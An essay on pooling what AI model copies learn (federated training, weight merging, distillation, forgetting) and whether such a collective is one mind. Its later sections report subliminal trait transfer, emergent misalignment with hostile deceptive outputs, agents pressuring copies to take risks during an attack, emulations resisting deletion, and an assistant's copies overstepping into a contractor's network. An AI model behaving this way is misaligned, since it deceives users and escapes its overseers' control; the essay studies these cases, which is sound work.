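When one copy of a model receives another copy's KV cache, it keeps the cache only until its own context ends. If a firm wants its AI workers to keep what they learn, it has to change their weights or have them write things down. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton argues that digital minds have a great advantage over people because thousands of identical agents can each look at different data, then share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes. A learner that can't do this has to mimic its teacher's outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful.

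In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their weights. He usually contrasts this with a sentence, which carries about 100 bits. That fits the estimate of 1 bit per character for a 20-word sentence, so the copies seem to communicate ten billion times as much as a sentence does.

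### How much a trillion-bit message can teach

A trillion bits is a fair, even low, estimate of the message's size, since each weight usually takes up 16 bits. But the receivers can learn much less than that. Suppose one copy trains on a 1,000-word email from a customer and sends the others the resulting change to all trillion weights, which takes up 2 terabytes. The email contains about 5,000 bits of information, and the other copies started from the same weights, so they could work out the same change by training on the email themselves. The message therefore gives them at most about 5,000 bits of new information, leaving aside any random choices in the training.

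Averaging saves each copy a lot of the work of absorbing what the others have learned, and this is the main source of the advantage Hinton describes. If 1,000 copies divide a million reports equally, each one trains on only 1,000 of them and still gets some benefit from the rest. A human manager has to read a report, or at least a summary, to learn anything from it.

If most of the trillion bits are unnecessary, it should be possible to leave them out. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, tested this with eight copies of a 512-million-weight model, which shared out 10 billion tokens of text. In standard training, the copies combine their changes after every step. In the group's own method, SparseLoCo, each copy trains alone for 15 steps, then sends only the largest few percent of its changes, rounded to 2 bits each.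 It keeps the remainder and adds it to its next update. The loss in this table measures how badly the model predicts new text, and the totals are the size of one update multiplied by the number of updates:

| Method | Share of changes sent | Total sent by each copy | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 100% | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, averaging every 15 steps | 100% | 84 GB | 2.76 |
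| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo almost matched standard training while sending about 890 times less data. Each copy trained on its own 1.25 billion tokens of text, or about 2.3 gigabytes at 15 bits per token. The standard updates were about a thousand times as large as that text, while the SparseLoCo updates were about the same size as the text.

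### Training copies together

Patel's firm would copy its workers and combine what they learn. Copying a trained model is routine and exact, because the weights are a file. Sending a trillion weights at 2 bytes each would take about 44 hours over a home internet connection of 100 megabits per second, and under 5 seconds at the 450 gigabytes per second available in some data centres.

Hinton's averaging is a form of joint training, in which the copies keep returning to the same weights while they learn. In standard training they do so at every step, often several times a second. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), each of eight copies instead trained separately on its own part of the data for 500 steps. The software then averaged the eight copies' weight changes, used the average to update a shared set of weights, and sent those weights back to every copy for the next round.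 The update also carried over some momentum from earlier rounds, which worked much better than plain averaging.

They compared this with other ways of training a 150-million-weight model. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 16, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

| Training | Time | Data | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
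| One copy | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight copies, combining changes at every step | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| Eight copies, combining changes every 500 steps | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One copy taking eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

The eight copies did slightly better when they communicated 500 times less. A single copy that worked through the same amount of text sequentially took longer but did better than the eight copies did in either case, because each of its steps could build on the one before.

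Adding more copies brought little further improvement. Perplexity was 15.02 with 8 copies, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64, although 64 copies read eight times as much text as 8. In this experiment, the model's learning grew much more slowly than the amount its copies read. Thousands of copies of a chatbot can certainly read thousands of times more than any one person, but this result raises doubt about Hinton's claim that they can learn thousands of times more by sharing their learning. The model was tiny by current standards, and larger ones may make better use of many copies.

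Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested how model size matters when the total amount of text stays the same. Compared with standard training, splitting the work among eight copies that synchronized every 30 steps raised the loss by 3.9% for a model with 35 million weights, but by only 1.1% for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger model did slightly better than with standard training. They correctly predicted that this method, DiLoCo, would also do better than standard training at 4 and 10 billion weights, with less than a hundredth of the communication.

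A firm's workers would see very different things, which might pull their weights in different directions. Engineers met this problem in federated learning, which began as a way to train a model on people's phones without collecting their data. Each phone trains a copy on its owner's data, and a server averages the results. Douillard and colleagues tested the effect of such differences by sorting their text into clusters by content and giving each copy a different cluster. The copies learned more slowly at first but ended up with about the same perplexity as copies trained on randomly mixed text. This is encouraging, but the copies synchronized 128 times during training, and they all had the same job of predicting text. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a single fact that only one copy had read survived the averaging.

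In DiLoCo, the copies wait for each other before averaging. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes the wait. Each copy sends its changes to a central program in the background and carries on training. Once a minimum number of copies have reported, the program averages their changes, giving more weight to copies that have processed more text. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips and frequent hardware failures, splitting the system into 16 such copies raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. Models trained this way were about as good as normally trained ones.

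The Google team achieved this by no longer requiring every part of the system to have the same weights at the same time. As with the divisions in Van Zandt's model, letting the parts work from slightly outdated weights was better than making them wait.

Joint training can work even between strangers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that anyone with suitable hardware could help train over an ordinary internet connection. The participants used SparseLoCo and sent one weight change in 64, with 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. That is about 0.22 bits per weight in the model, less than a quarter of Hinton's figure of 1 bit per connection. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. On a test of common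 sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Llama 2. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models differed in their data and training recipes, so these results show only that such training can work at a fairly large scale.

Because anyone could join, the project also had to check participants' work. A program tested whether some of the updates improved the model, and penalized participants whose updates helped more on other people's data than on their own, since this suggested copying. It also kept any one participant from dominating the average with an unusually large update. A firm that merged weight changes from its workers would also need some way to check them, since a weight change can be as misleading as a dishonest report.

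### Merging copies that have learned apart

Jointly trained copies never get far from each other, but Patel's specialists would work apart, perhaps for months, before the central AI reabsorbed them. Combining them at that point is weight merging, and it is much harder. Write θ₀ for the weights all the copies started from and θ₁ to θₖ for their weights after training separately. The simplest method is to average them:

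θ = (θ₁ + … + θₖ) / k

Task arithmetic works with each copy's change, vᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, and adds a multiple of all the changes to the original weights:

θ = θ₀ + λ(v₁ + … + vₖ)

Setting λ to 1/k averages the changes. Suppose 100 copies each learn a different thing, and their changes are equally large and point in unrelated directions. The sum of those changes is then √100, or 10, times as long as any one of them.

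| λ | How much of each change remains | Distance from the original weights, compared with one copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 (plain average) | 1% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 |

Averaging the weights of 100 copies keeps only a hundredth of each copy's change, which is probably too little for any of the lessons to have much effect. Adding the changes in full keeps all of them, but moves the model ten times further from its starting point than any single copy moved. Each copy learned its lesson while the rest of its weights stayed close to their original values. In the merged model, the 99 other changes have moved those weights, so the lessons can interfere with each other.

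Averaging is much more useful when the copies have learned the same thing. If 100 copies train on one task with different settings, each copy's changes have a part shared by all the copies and a part unique to that copy. The average keeps the shared part in full, while the unique parts mostly cancel and shrink to about a tenth of their usual size. This is a good explanation of why averaging gave Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues more accurate models in *Model soups* (2022). The averaged model ran as fast as a single one.

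The copies must also start from the same weights. Two networks that began with different random weights may use different internal units for the same job, so averaging each weight in one with the matching weight in the other would mix weights that do unrelated jobs.

Later methods try to reduce interference. TIES, which Prateek Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, first discards each copy's smaller changes. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose three copies change a weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4. The plain average is about +0.13, but TIES leaves out the −0.4 and gives +0.4. If each of the 100 lessons affected only a few weights, and no two affected the same ones, TIES would keep them all at full strength. Another method, DARE, drops some of each copy's changes at random and enlarges the rest.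 Neither method can help much when two lessons require opposite changes to the same weight.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured what happens as more models join the merge. They trained nine specialists from each of several base models, which had between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. Five of the nine learned branches of mathematics, three learned sciences and one learned programming. The group then built 10,866 merged models using averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. The average loss of a merge of k specialists with N weights each closely followed

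L(N, k) = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

L∞ is the loss that merging approaches as the number of specialists grows, A is the improvement still available, and b is a small correction. If b is zero, merging five specialists gives 80% of the possible improvement over using one, and merging nine gives 89%. Larger models had lower losses and needed fewer specialists to get close to the limit. The choice of merging method mattered less with larger models and more specialists.

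Wang and colleagues explain the formula with a theory that holds the total weight on all the changes fixed, so each change counts for less as more specialists join. With very many specialists, the result approaches the original model plus the average change. The formula's second term shrinks because the differences between specialists cancel out. This suggests that falling loss is not good news for Patel's firm, because those differences would include everything that only one copy had learned.

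Wang and colleagues report that merged models predicted text almost as well as one model trained on all the subjects together, and that merging took negligible computing. They did not measure whether the merged models could solve problems. They also never merged more than nine specialists, and those probably had much in common, since all of them learned from solutions written by the same model, DeepSeek-R1. A firm with a hundred copies that had each learned something unrelated would be well outside the tested range.

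A specialist that trains for longer can also be harder to merge. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compares image models that trained on their own tasks for 256 steps with ones that trained for 2,048. The longer-trained models averaged 90.0% accuracy on their own tasks, compared with 88.4% for the shorter-trained ones. But merging the shorter-trained models with task arithmetic, TIES or DARE gave about 3% higher accuracy than merging the longer-trained ones. The difference was even larger for language models, and the pattern held in models with up to 3 billion weights.

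This creates a problem for a firm that lets its copies work apart for a while, as the route-finding experiments suggest it should. If the copies train their weights throughout that time, they may be hard to merge by the time they have something worth sharing. The firm could share ideas and weights on different schedules, for example by merging weights often but waiting longer before the copies share their working theories.

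### Keeping the lessons separate

A firm can avoid interference by not combining the lessons at all. One common way is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on. For a table of weights W₀, the adapted version is

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

B is a tall, narrow table with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α sets how strongly the add-on counts. The number r is called the rank. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536, which is 1/256 as many.

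A firm could store 100 add-ons, one for each lesson, and have a copy load whichever it needs. Each lesson would then work as well as when a copy first learned it. But the copy has to select the right one, and a job that needs two lessons at once requires two add-ons. Adding them together is task arithmetic again, with the same risk of interference.

The copies can also write down what they have learned. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a format for this called Agent Skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes programs, for a particular kind of job. The model reads a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions when a task seems to need them. At 50 words each, the descriptions of 100 skills would take up about 6,500 tokens of context.

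Skill files have the same weaknesses as an employee manual. The writer has to know what matters and put it into words. The reader has to recognize when a file is relevant, and teams of AI agents have often failed to ask for a document they needed. Each copy also has to reread the instructions in every new context, whereas a lesson trained into the weights is there from the start.

For the 100 copies with different lessons, though, writing the lessons down may be the best available method. Adding a hundredth file leaves the other ninety-nine unchanged. A person can read, correct or delete a file, and a model with completely different weights can use it. Human call-centre agents also gained the most lasting benefit when they had written down specific advice from a colleague.

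### Distillation and unintended lessons

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, which combines skills in one set of weights without adding up weight changes. The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities as well as from the words it outputs. If the teacher assigns a 70% probability to a delivery on Tuesday and 20% to Wednesday, the student can learn more from those numbers than from the word "Tuesday" alone.

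The 100 specialists could each write examples of what they had learned, and the firm could train one student on all of them together. Training would adjust the student's weights to fit all the examples at once, which merging finished models doesn't do. The student could also have a different size or design from its teachers. But the firm has to pay for a training run and know which examples to ask for. If a specialist has learned to handle a rare kind of complaint but none of its examples includes that kind, the student won't learn how to handle it.

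A student can also pick up something that nobody intended to teach. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. In one example, they told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the numbers from its answers and trained a student on them. The student then sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal, although the training data never mentioned animals. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or closely matched weights, as copies in an AI firm would.

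Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models and found that the effect was fragile. It was strongest at middling LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an add-on. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a model's context. In one test, a student of a teacher that favoured wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. Without the extra training, the figure was 8.9%. Llama 3.1, one of the model families they tested, didn't show the effect.

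These results make accidental transfer less likely in general, but they don't rule it out in a firm. It occurred with a shared starting point, LoRA training and the same system prompt at work as in training, and a company could easily have all three. The effect can be very strong. When Nief and colleagues trained and tested with a prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT, the student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers. Cloud and colleagues got some of their most reliable results through OpenAI's commercial training service, whose methods are not public, so it isn't clear whether the LoRA explanation applies to those results.

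If a firm trained its copies on each other's work, a preference that one of them had acquired might spread without appearing in any message, and reading the training data would not reveal it. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and others that points to a possible defence. The trait seems to pass through the tokens that teacher and student would have predicted differently, and leaving those tokens out of the training eliminated the effect. But those are also the tokens from which a student has the most to learn.

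### Learning on the job

Merging and distillation assume that a copy's work has changed its weights in a lasting and useful way. This is hard to achieve because the same weights serve many skills. Training a copy on a month of contract negotiations adjusts its weights to make it better at negotiating, but nothing in that data prevents it from getting worse at programming. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

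One remedy is to mix old material in with the new. In the last phase of their training run, Lidin and colleagues took about a quarter of the data from ordinary web text, the kind the model had learned from earlier. This works if the firm still has suitable old data, but it means paying for the same training again.

How much a model forgets depends on how far its behaviour moves. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that one can predict forgetting from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's answers before and after training, measured on the new task:

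KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(a) log₂ (π₀(a) / π(a))

Here π₀(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the old and new versions give to an answer a. Suppose the old version chose between two answers with equal probability. If a new version prefers the first answer by 60% to 40%, the divergence is 0.03 bits. If it prefers that answer by 90% to 10%, the divergence is 0.74 bits. If these two new versions were equally good at the task, the one with the smaller divergence would probably have forgotten less.

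This may explain why the type of training matters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, even ones it would almost never have given. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and learns to give the high-scoring ones more often, which tends to keep it closer to what it already does. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models in instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and produced equal or better results on the new task. The paper traced this advantage to training on the model's own answers rather than to other features of the method.

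*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports similar results in robotics. Robot-control models forgot little when they learned tasks in sequence by reinforcement learning, but forgot more with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may be slower, though. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which tests a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on science questions, it left more of the model's internal circuits intact but took longer to teach the new task. The paper also reports that the KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting.

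Later experiments make reinforcement learning look like less of a solution. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that models handling images and text still forgot earlier tasks when they learned new ones by reinforcement learning. *TSRL* (October 2026) proposes combining the two kinds of training for AI agents and still treats forgetting as a problem to overcome. Reinforcement learning also needs something to score each answer. Arithmetic is easy to score, but a firm may not know for a year whether a negotiation went well.

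*RL's Razor* describes the models of September 2025 as largely static once deployed. That month, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton told a conference that AI still lacked continual learning, according to the Shanghai government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). Research in 2026 has made forgetting easier to reduce, but it has not shown that a general-purpose model can keep updating its own weights while it works without losing other abilities.

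What such a model learns from its work can still outlast a single conversation in two ways. The model can save notes or skill files and reread them later, or its developer can collect records from many copies and train a new version on them, as Tesla does with its driving software. Training puts the lessons into the weights of every copy, and no merging is needed because the developer receives the experience as data. Training is also slow, like the van full of hard drives. The new weights carry trillions of bits, but a lesson from Monday's negotiation may take weeks or months to reach the other copies this way, while a written note could reach them within seconds.

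## Whether a fully connected collective would be one mind

Suppose the copies in an AI firm could share everything they learned, instantly and without loss. Whether they would then be one mind depends on what "one mind" means. A healthy person has at least four kinds of unity at once, but these may not always occur together.

A collective has shared knowledge if every member can use whatever any member knows. It has shared goals if its members want the same outcome. It has consistent judgment and action if the positions it takes as a group fit together and its members act on them. It has a single stream of experience if there is something it is like to be the whole group, in addition to what it is like to be each member. A group can have some of these properties without the others. Two chess players see the same board but want opposite results. An appeal court can issue consistent rulings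 for decades, yet few people think the court itself feels anything. Bostrom's scale from loose to tight integration doesn't separate these properties, and more bandwidth affects each of them differently.

### Shared knowledge

Bandwidth helps most directly with sharing knowledge. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, imagine an economist whose brain is connected to a physicist's. Some pattern in economics may resemble one in physics in a way that only someone who knew both fields deeply would notice. The two could explain their fields to each other at length, but they would first have to know it was worth doing. If each could draw on the other's memory as easily as on their own, the resemblance might occur to one of them without such a conversation.

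AI agents that communicate in text have the same difficulty. They have failed to request documents that a colleague held, even when their task indicated that information was missing.

A wider channel would help, but each copy could still use only as much of this shared knowledge as it could absorb. Training everything into one set of weights comes closer to what Sotala and Valpola describe, though it brings back interference and forgetting.

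### Three judges who have heard everything

People who know the same facts can still judge them differently, and the group's view may then contradict itself. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses an example from legal scholarship in which three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

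| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In another of their examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each worker doubts a different premise. Each premise therefore has majority support, but all three workers reject the sacrifice. List and Pettit specify that the workers have already talked it over, so the inconsistency doesn't come from a lack of information.

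To estimate how often this could happen, suppose each judge is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on the two premises, independently of the others. A panel of three would then contradict itself in 6 of 64 cases, or 9%. On these assumptions, the rate rises toward 25% as the group grows, because in a very large group both premises win majorities about a quarter of the time but the conclusion almost never does.

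A court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deriving the verdict from them. The defendant is then liable, although two of the three judges disagree. The court can instead vote only on the verdict, but then it has no consistent set of reasons for that verdict.

No voting rule solves the problem in general without giving up something else. List (2011), in *Group communication and the transformation of judgments*, states one version of the result. Suppose a rule must accept any combination of consistent individual views, always produce a complete and consistent group view, and preserve a view that all the members share. Suppose it must also settle every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. The only rule that meets all these conditions adopts one particular member's view on everything.

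Patel's central AI would come close to this, since the whole firm would follow its one vision. But a human firm can also put one person in charge, so this kind of consistency doesn't require unusual bandwidth. The drawback is that the other members' judgments no longer count.

List also asks whether discussion before the vote could remove the contradiction. If each judge adopted the majority's answer to each question, all three would hold the court's contradictory beliefs that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it and that he isn't liable.

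List proves that a discussion that takes one question at a time can't change anybody's mind if it meets four modest conditions: it works for any consistent starting views, leaves everyone consistent, preserves complete agreement and doesn't always ignore what people thought before. Discussion can meet these conditions and still change minds if it considers connected questions together. A wide channel should help, because members could exchange whole chains of reasoning instead of single answers. But members could then gain by misstating their view on one question to influence another. The same is true of voting. If the court votes only on the premises, Judge 1 can free the defendant by pretending to doubt the contract.

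Majority voting can give consistent answers even when the members disagree. The condition in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) is that the members can be lined up in a single order so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, the middle member then agrees with the majority on every question, so the majority's answers are as consistent as that member's.

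Copies with the same weights and the same evidence meet this condition easily, because they tend to give the same answers. Randomness in how a model picks its words could still make them differ on close questions. The evidence has to be identical, since a different prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. Copies doing different jobs would not normally have identical contexts.

If the copies always agree, the firm loses the benefit of a second opinion. Suppose the contract was valid and the defendant breached it. Each judge has an 80% chance of being right about each of these premises, and errors on the two are independent.

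| Who decides | Chance of the right verdict |
| --- | --- |
| One judge, or three who always agree | 64% |
| Three independent judges voting on the verdict | 70% |
| Three independent judges voting on each premise | 80% |

If there was a valid contract but no breach, the figures are 84%, 93% and 91%. The independent judges do better in both cases, though only they ever face the dilemma. Copies of an AI model are probably closer to the identical judges, because their errors are strongly correlated.

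### Whether copies want the same thing

Patel writes that in a firm of copies "there is no principal-agent problem", meaning that employees would pursue only the firm's interests. Carl Shulman had already argued for something similar in more detail in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He considers emulations, which would be programs that reproduce the workings of particular human brains. He uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

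Such a group could be very productive. People's output varies with tiredness and boredom, so a superorganism could save an emulation's state at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than about an hour. The group could also test different training methods on thousands of copies and keep only the most successful ones. An emulation that cared about its own survival would object to both practices.

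Competition would favour emulations that were willing to be deleted. Emulations would be cheap to copy, so their wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of hardware. A group with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for computing power. Shulman doesn't think willingness to be deleted would require a strange psychology. Soldiers already risk their lives for a cause, and in a survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed her body and built an exact copy elsewhere. In a talk hosted by the Oxford Martin School, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he applied the argument to intelligent software in general.

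Shulman's superorganisms get their shared goals from selection and testing. Copying alone would not be enough, because two copies with exactly the same values can still be rivals if each wants itself to keep running and there is hardware for only one. Shulman discusses a related case, an emulation who cares about copies made from her but not about other copies of her own original. He argues that she would want her descendants to care about each other and could train them to do so.

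Copies may also change as their experiences differ. Shulman accepts this and proposes that copies agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the same tested state. This would keep them loyal, but it conflicts with Patel's plan to learn from everything the copies see, because the replacements would lack what the deleted copies had learned. Shulman does allow for new saved states after a copy has learned something, but the firm would presumably have to test each of these again, because the learning might have changed the copy's goals.

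Experiments on language models support this worry. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour much more broadly. In the best-known experiment, GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then expressed hostility to people and gave deceptive advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Versions trained on secure code did not. Later work traced such changes to directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Training on insecure code moves the model along a direction for malice that already existed. A firm that trained AI specialists on their departments' work might therefore change more than their skills, though probably seldom so dramatically.

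Copies with identical weights can have different preferences, because a prompt can change the character a model adopts. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Gilg and colleagues that found a direction in a model's internal activations tracking how much the model likes a task. The signal is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a fraudulent email when the model acts as its usual helpful assistant, but it becomes strong for the fraudulent email when the model takes on a malicious character.

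A firm would also create differences between copies by assigning them different tasks. If one copy has to cut purchasing costs and another has to keep suppliers happy, they may argue over when to pay a bill even though neither's character has changed. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some agents pressured others running the same model to take risks for the group.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form for companies that AIs would run and humans would own. Control of valuable resources would give the AI managers a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect them to run audits and test any new subagents. If a manager has to check its own copies this way, the principal-agent problem still exists, though it may be much milder than in a human firm.

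More bandwidth might make it easier to check for conflicts, but it wouldn't resolve them. Patel's claim is most plausible for copies that start from a tested state, work briefly on a common task and then stop. It is less plausible for specialist copies that learn for months in different departments, whose experience would be most worth merging.

### Joining two brains

Sotala and Valpola suggest that directly connecting two brains could not only improve communication but also merge two minds into one, which they call coalescence. Their model is the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Surgeons have cut it in some people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading. Like the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, Sotala and Valpola hold that this leaves two minds, each with its own knowledge, preferences and attention. If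 so, connecting two brains should merge their minds. They guess that this would take at least millions of connections, while one of the implants they cite had 96 electrodes.

The brains would also have to learn to use the connection. Each area of the cortex learns from experience what signals from other areas mean. Sotala and Valpola therefore expect a brain to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with an "exocortex", an artificial extension that could link it to other brains. Copies of an AI model can avoid much of this delay because training has already made their internal states compatible.

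Sotala and Valpola expect that two directly connected brains would have a single focus of attention, because competing trains of thought in one cortex would interfere with each other. A firm probably wouldn't want this, since a mind that can attend to only one thing can't talk to a thousand customers at once, as a thousand separate copies can. Sotala and Valpola prefer a design in which several trains of thought run at the same time and draw on one pool of memories.

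They also point out that merging could reveal a conflict of goals. Two minds might join to promote communism and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Or the merged mind might develop preferences that neither had before.

The evidence from split-brain patients is more disputed than Sotala and Valpola's paper suggests. In the classic experiments, a patient looked straight ahead while a word appeared briefly on the left, so only the right half of her brain received it. She would typically say she had seen nothing, because speech depends mainly on the left half. Yet her left hand, which the right half controls, could pick out the object the word named. This looks like two minds with different knowledge.

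Yaïr Pinto and colleagues challenged that interpretation in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). The two patients they tested could report, in speech or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in their field of view, and where it was. But they couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that cutting the corpus callosum divides perception but leaves one conscious person.

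Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and colleagues replied in 2018 that there are other explanations. Each half of the brain has some control over the arm on its own side. One half can also pick up hints from the other through the body, such as a slight movement of the head or eyes. Researchers call this cross-cueing, and it could be enough for the tasks the patients did well. Reporting whether something appeared takes one bit, and choosing among eight places takes three. Comparing two detailed pictures, which the patients failed to do, takes many more.

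Neither interpretation suggests that bandwidth is a good measure of unity. If Pinto and colleagues are right, a person can still be one conscious agent after losing about 200 million connections, though deeper paths in the brain remain. If the critics are right, two minds that exchange only a few bits can look like one in everyday life. People born without a corpus callosum mostly don't show the classic split-brain effects, apparently because their brains develop other connections.

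Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are the best-known case of two naturally connected brains. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue links their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay most sensory signals to the cortex. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees, tastes and feels. Susan Dominus wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2011 that Tatiana, who disliked ketchup, had tried to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista was eating it.

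The twins have different tastes and personalities, and each speaks of herself as a separate person. If the reports are accurate, two people can share sensations from birth without developing the same preferences or becoming one person. The evidence comes mostly from observation, with few controlled tests, and nobody has measured how much information the bridge carries. The case also can't show what would happen if a connection as large as the corpus callosum joined two cortices.

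### Whether a group could have experiences

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) that a loosely connected group might already have experiences of its own. Materialists think consciousness depends on how matter is organized. The features they usually consider important include a rich exchange of information, flexible responses to the environment and some self-monitoring. The United States has all of these, since its people communicate constantly, its government reacts to threats and it takes a census.

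Schwitzgebel uses two imaginary alien species to argue that a country could be conscious even though it is spread out and made up of separate people. One species has a brain distributed among detachable limbs, and the other has a colony of insects in its head. He thinks materialists would have to accept that these aliens were conscious if they behaved as intelligently as we do, and that it would then be hard to deny that the United States is conscious too. His conclusion depends on materialism being true, so a reader who finds it absurd could take it as a reason to doubt materialism.

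Christian List's *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018) accepts that a company can be an agent with beliefs and goals, but argues tentatively that it has no experiences. List relies on integrated information theory, which says roughly that a system is conscious to the extent that the whole does more than its parts would do separately. According to the theory, only the most integrated level is conscious. A person's brain is much more integrated than the company she works for, so the experiences belong to the employees.

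On this theory, the amount of data that members exchange doesn't determine whether they form one mind. A firm could send the same huge file to a million copies and hardly integrate them at all. If the whole became more integrated than any of its members, the theory implies that the members would stop being conscious individually. Its leading supporters also think that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever software they run. If they are right, a firm of AI models on such computers would have no stream of experience, however much bandwidth it had.

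Luke Roelofs argues in *Combining Minds* (2019) that experience can exist at more than one level, with conscious minds as parts of a larger conscious mind. A collective could then be both one mind and many, because it could have experiences without its members losing theirs. Sebo says in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, a talk based on joint work with Roelofs, that such minds could upset our individualistic ideas about what we owe each other.

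This disagreement matters a great deal for how people should treat an AI firm, but it does not affect the claim that the firm would outperform human organizations. A firm with no experiences could still share knowledge perfectly and make consistent decisions.

### Counting minds when one model runs many times

If a firm runs a thousand copies of a model, it is unclear how many minds it has, even before the copies are connected. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. Months later, the FBI arrives because some AI involved in the work had used a defence contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen. Legal penalties require identifying which agent to penalize, so for this purpose they look for units with stable and coherent goals.

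The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation. As Beckmann and Butlin explain his view, the model itself is a poor candidate for what the user talks to because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. The hardware is also a poor candidate because one conversation can move from a server in New York to one in Texas, and a single chip can process many conversations at once.

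Chalmers thinks the same entity continues even if the company switches to another model halfway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think there is a new mind after the switch, because the new model can't use the old one's stored keys and values (the KV cache). They cite an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". Claude represented the word "rabbit" internally before it started the line, and the cache carried this plan forward. A different model that took over after two words would see the words but not the plan, and might choose another ending.

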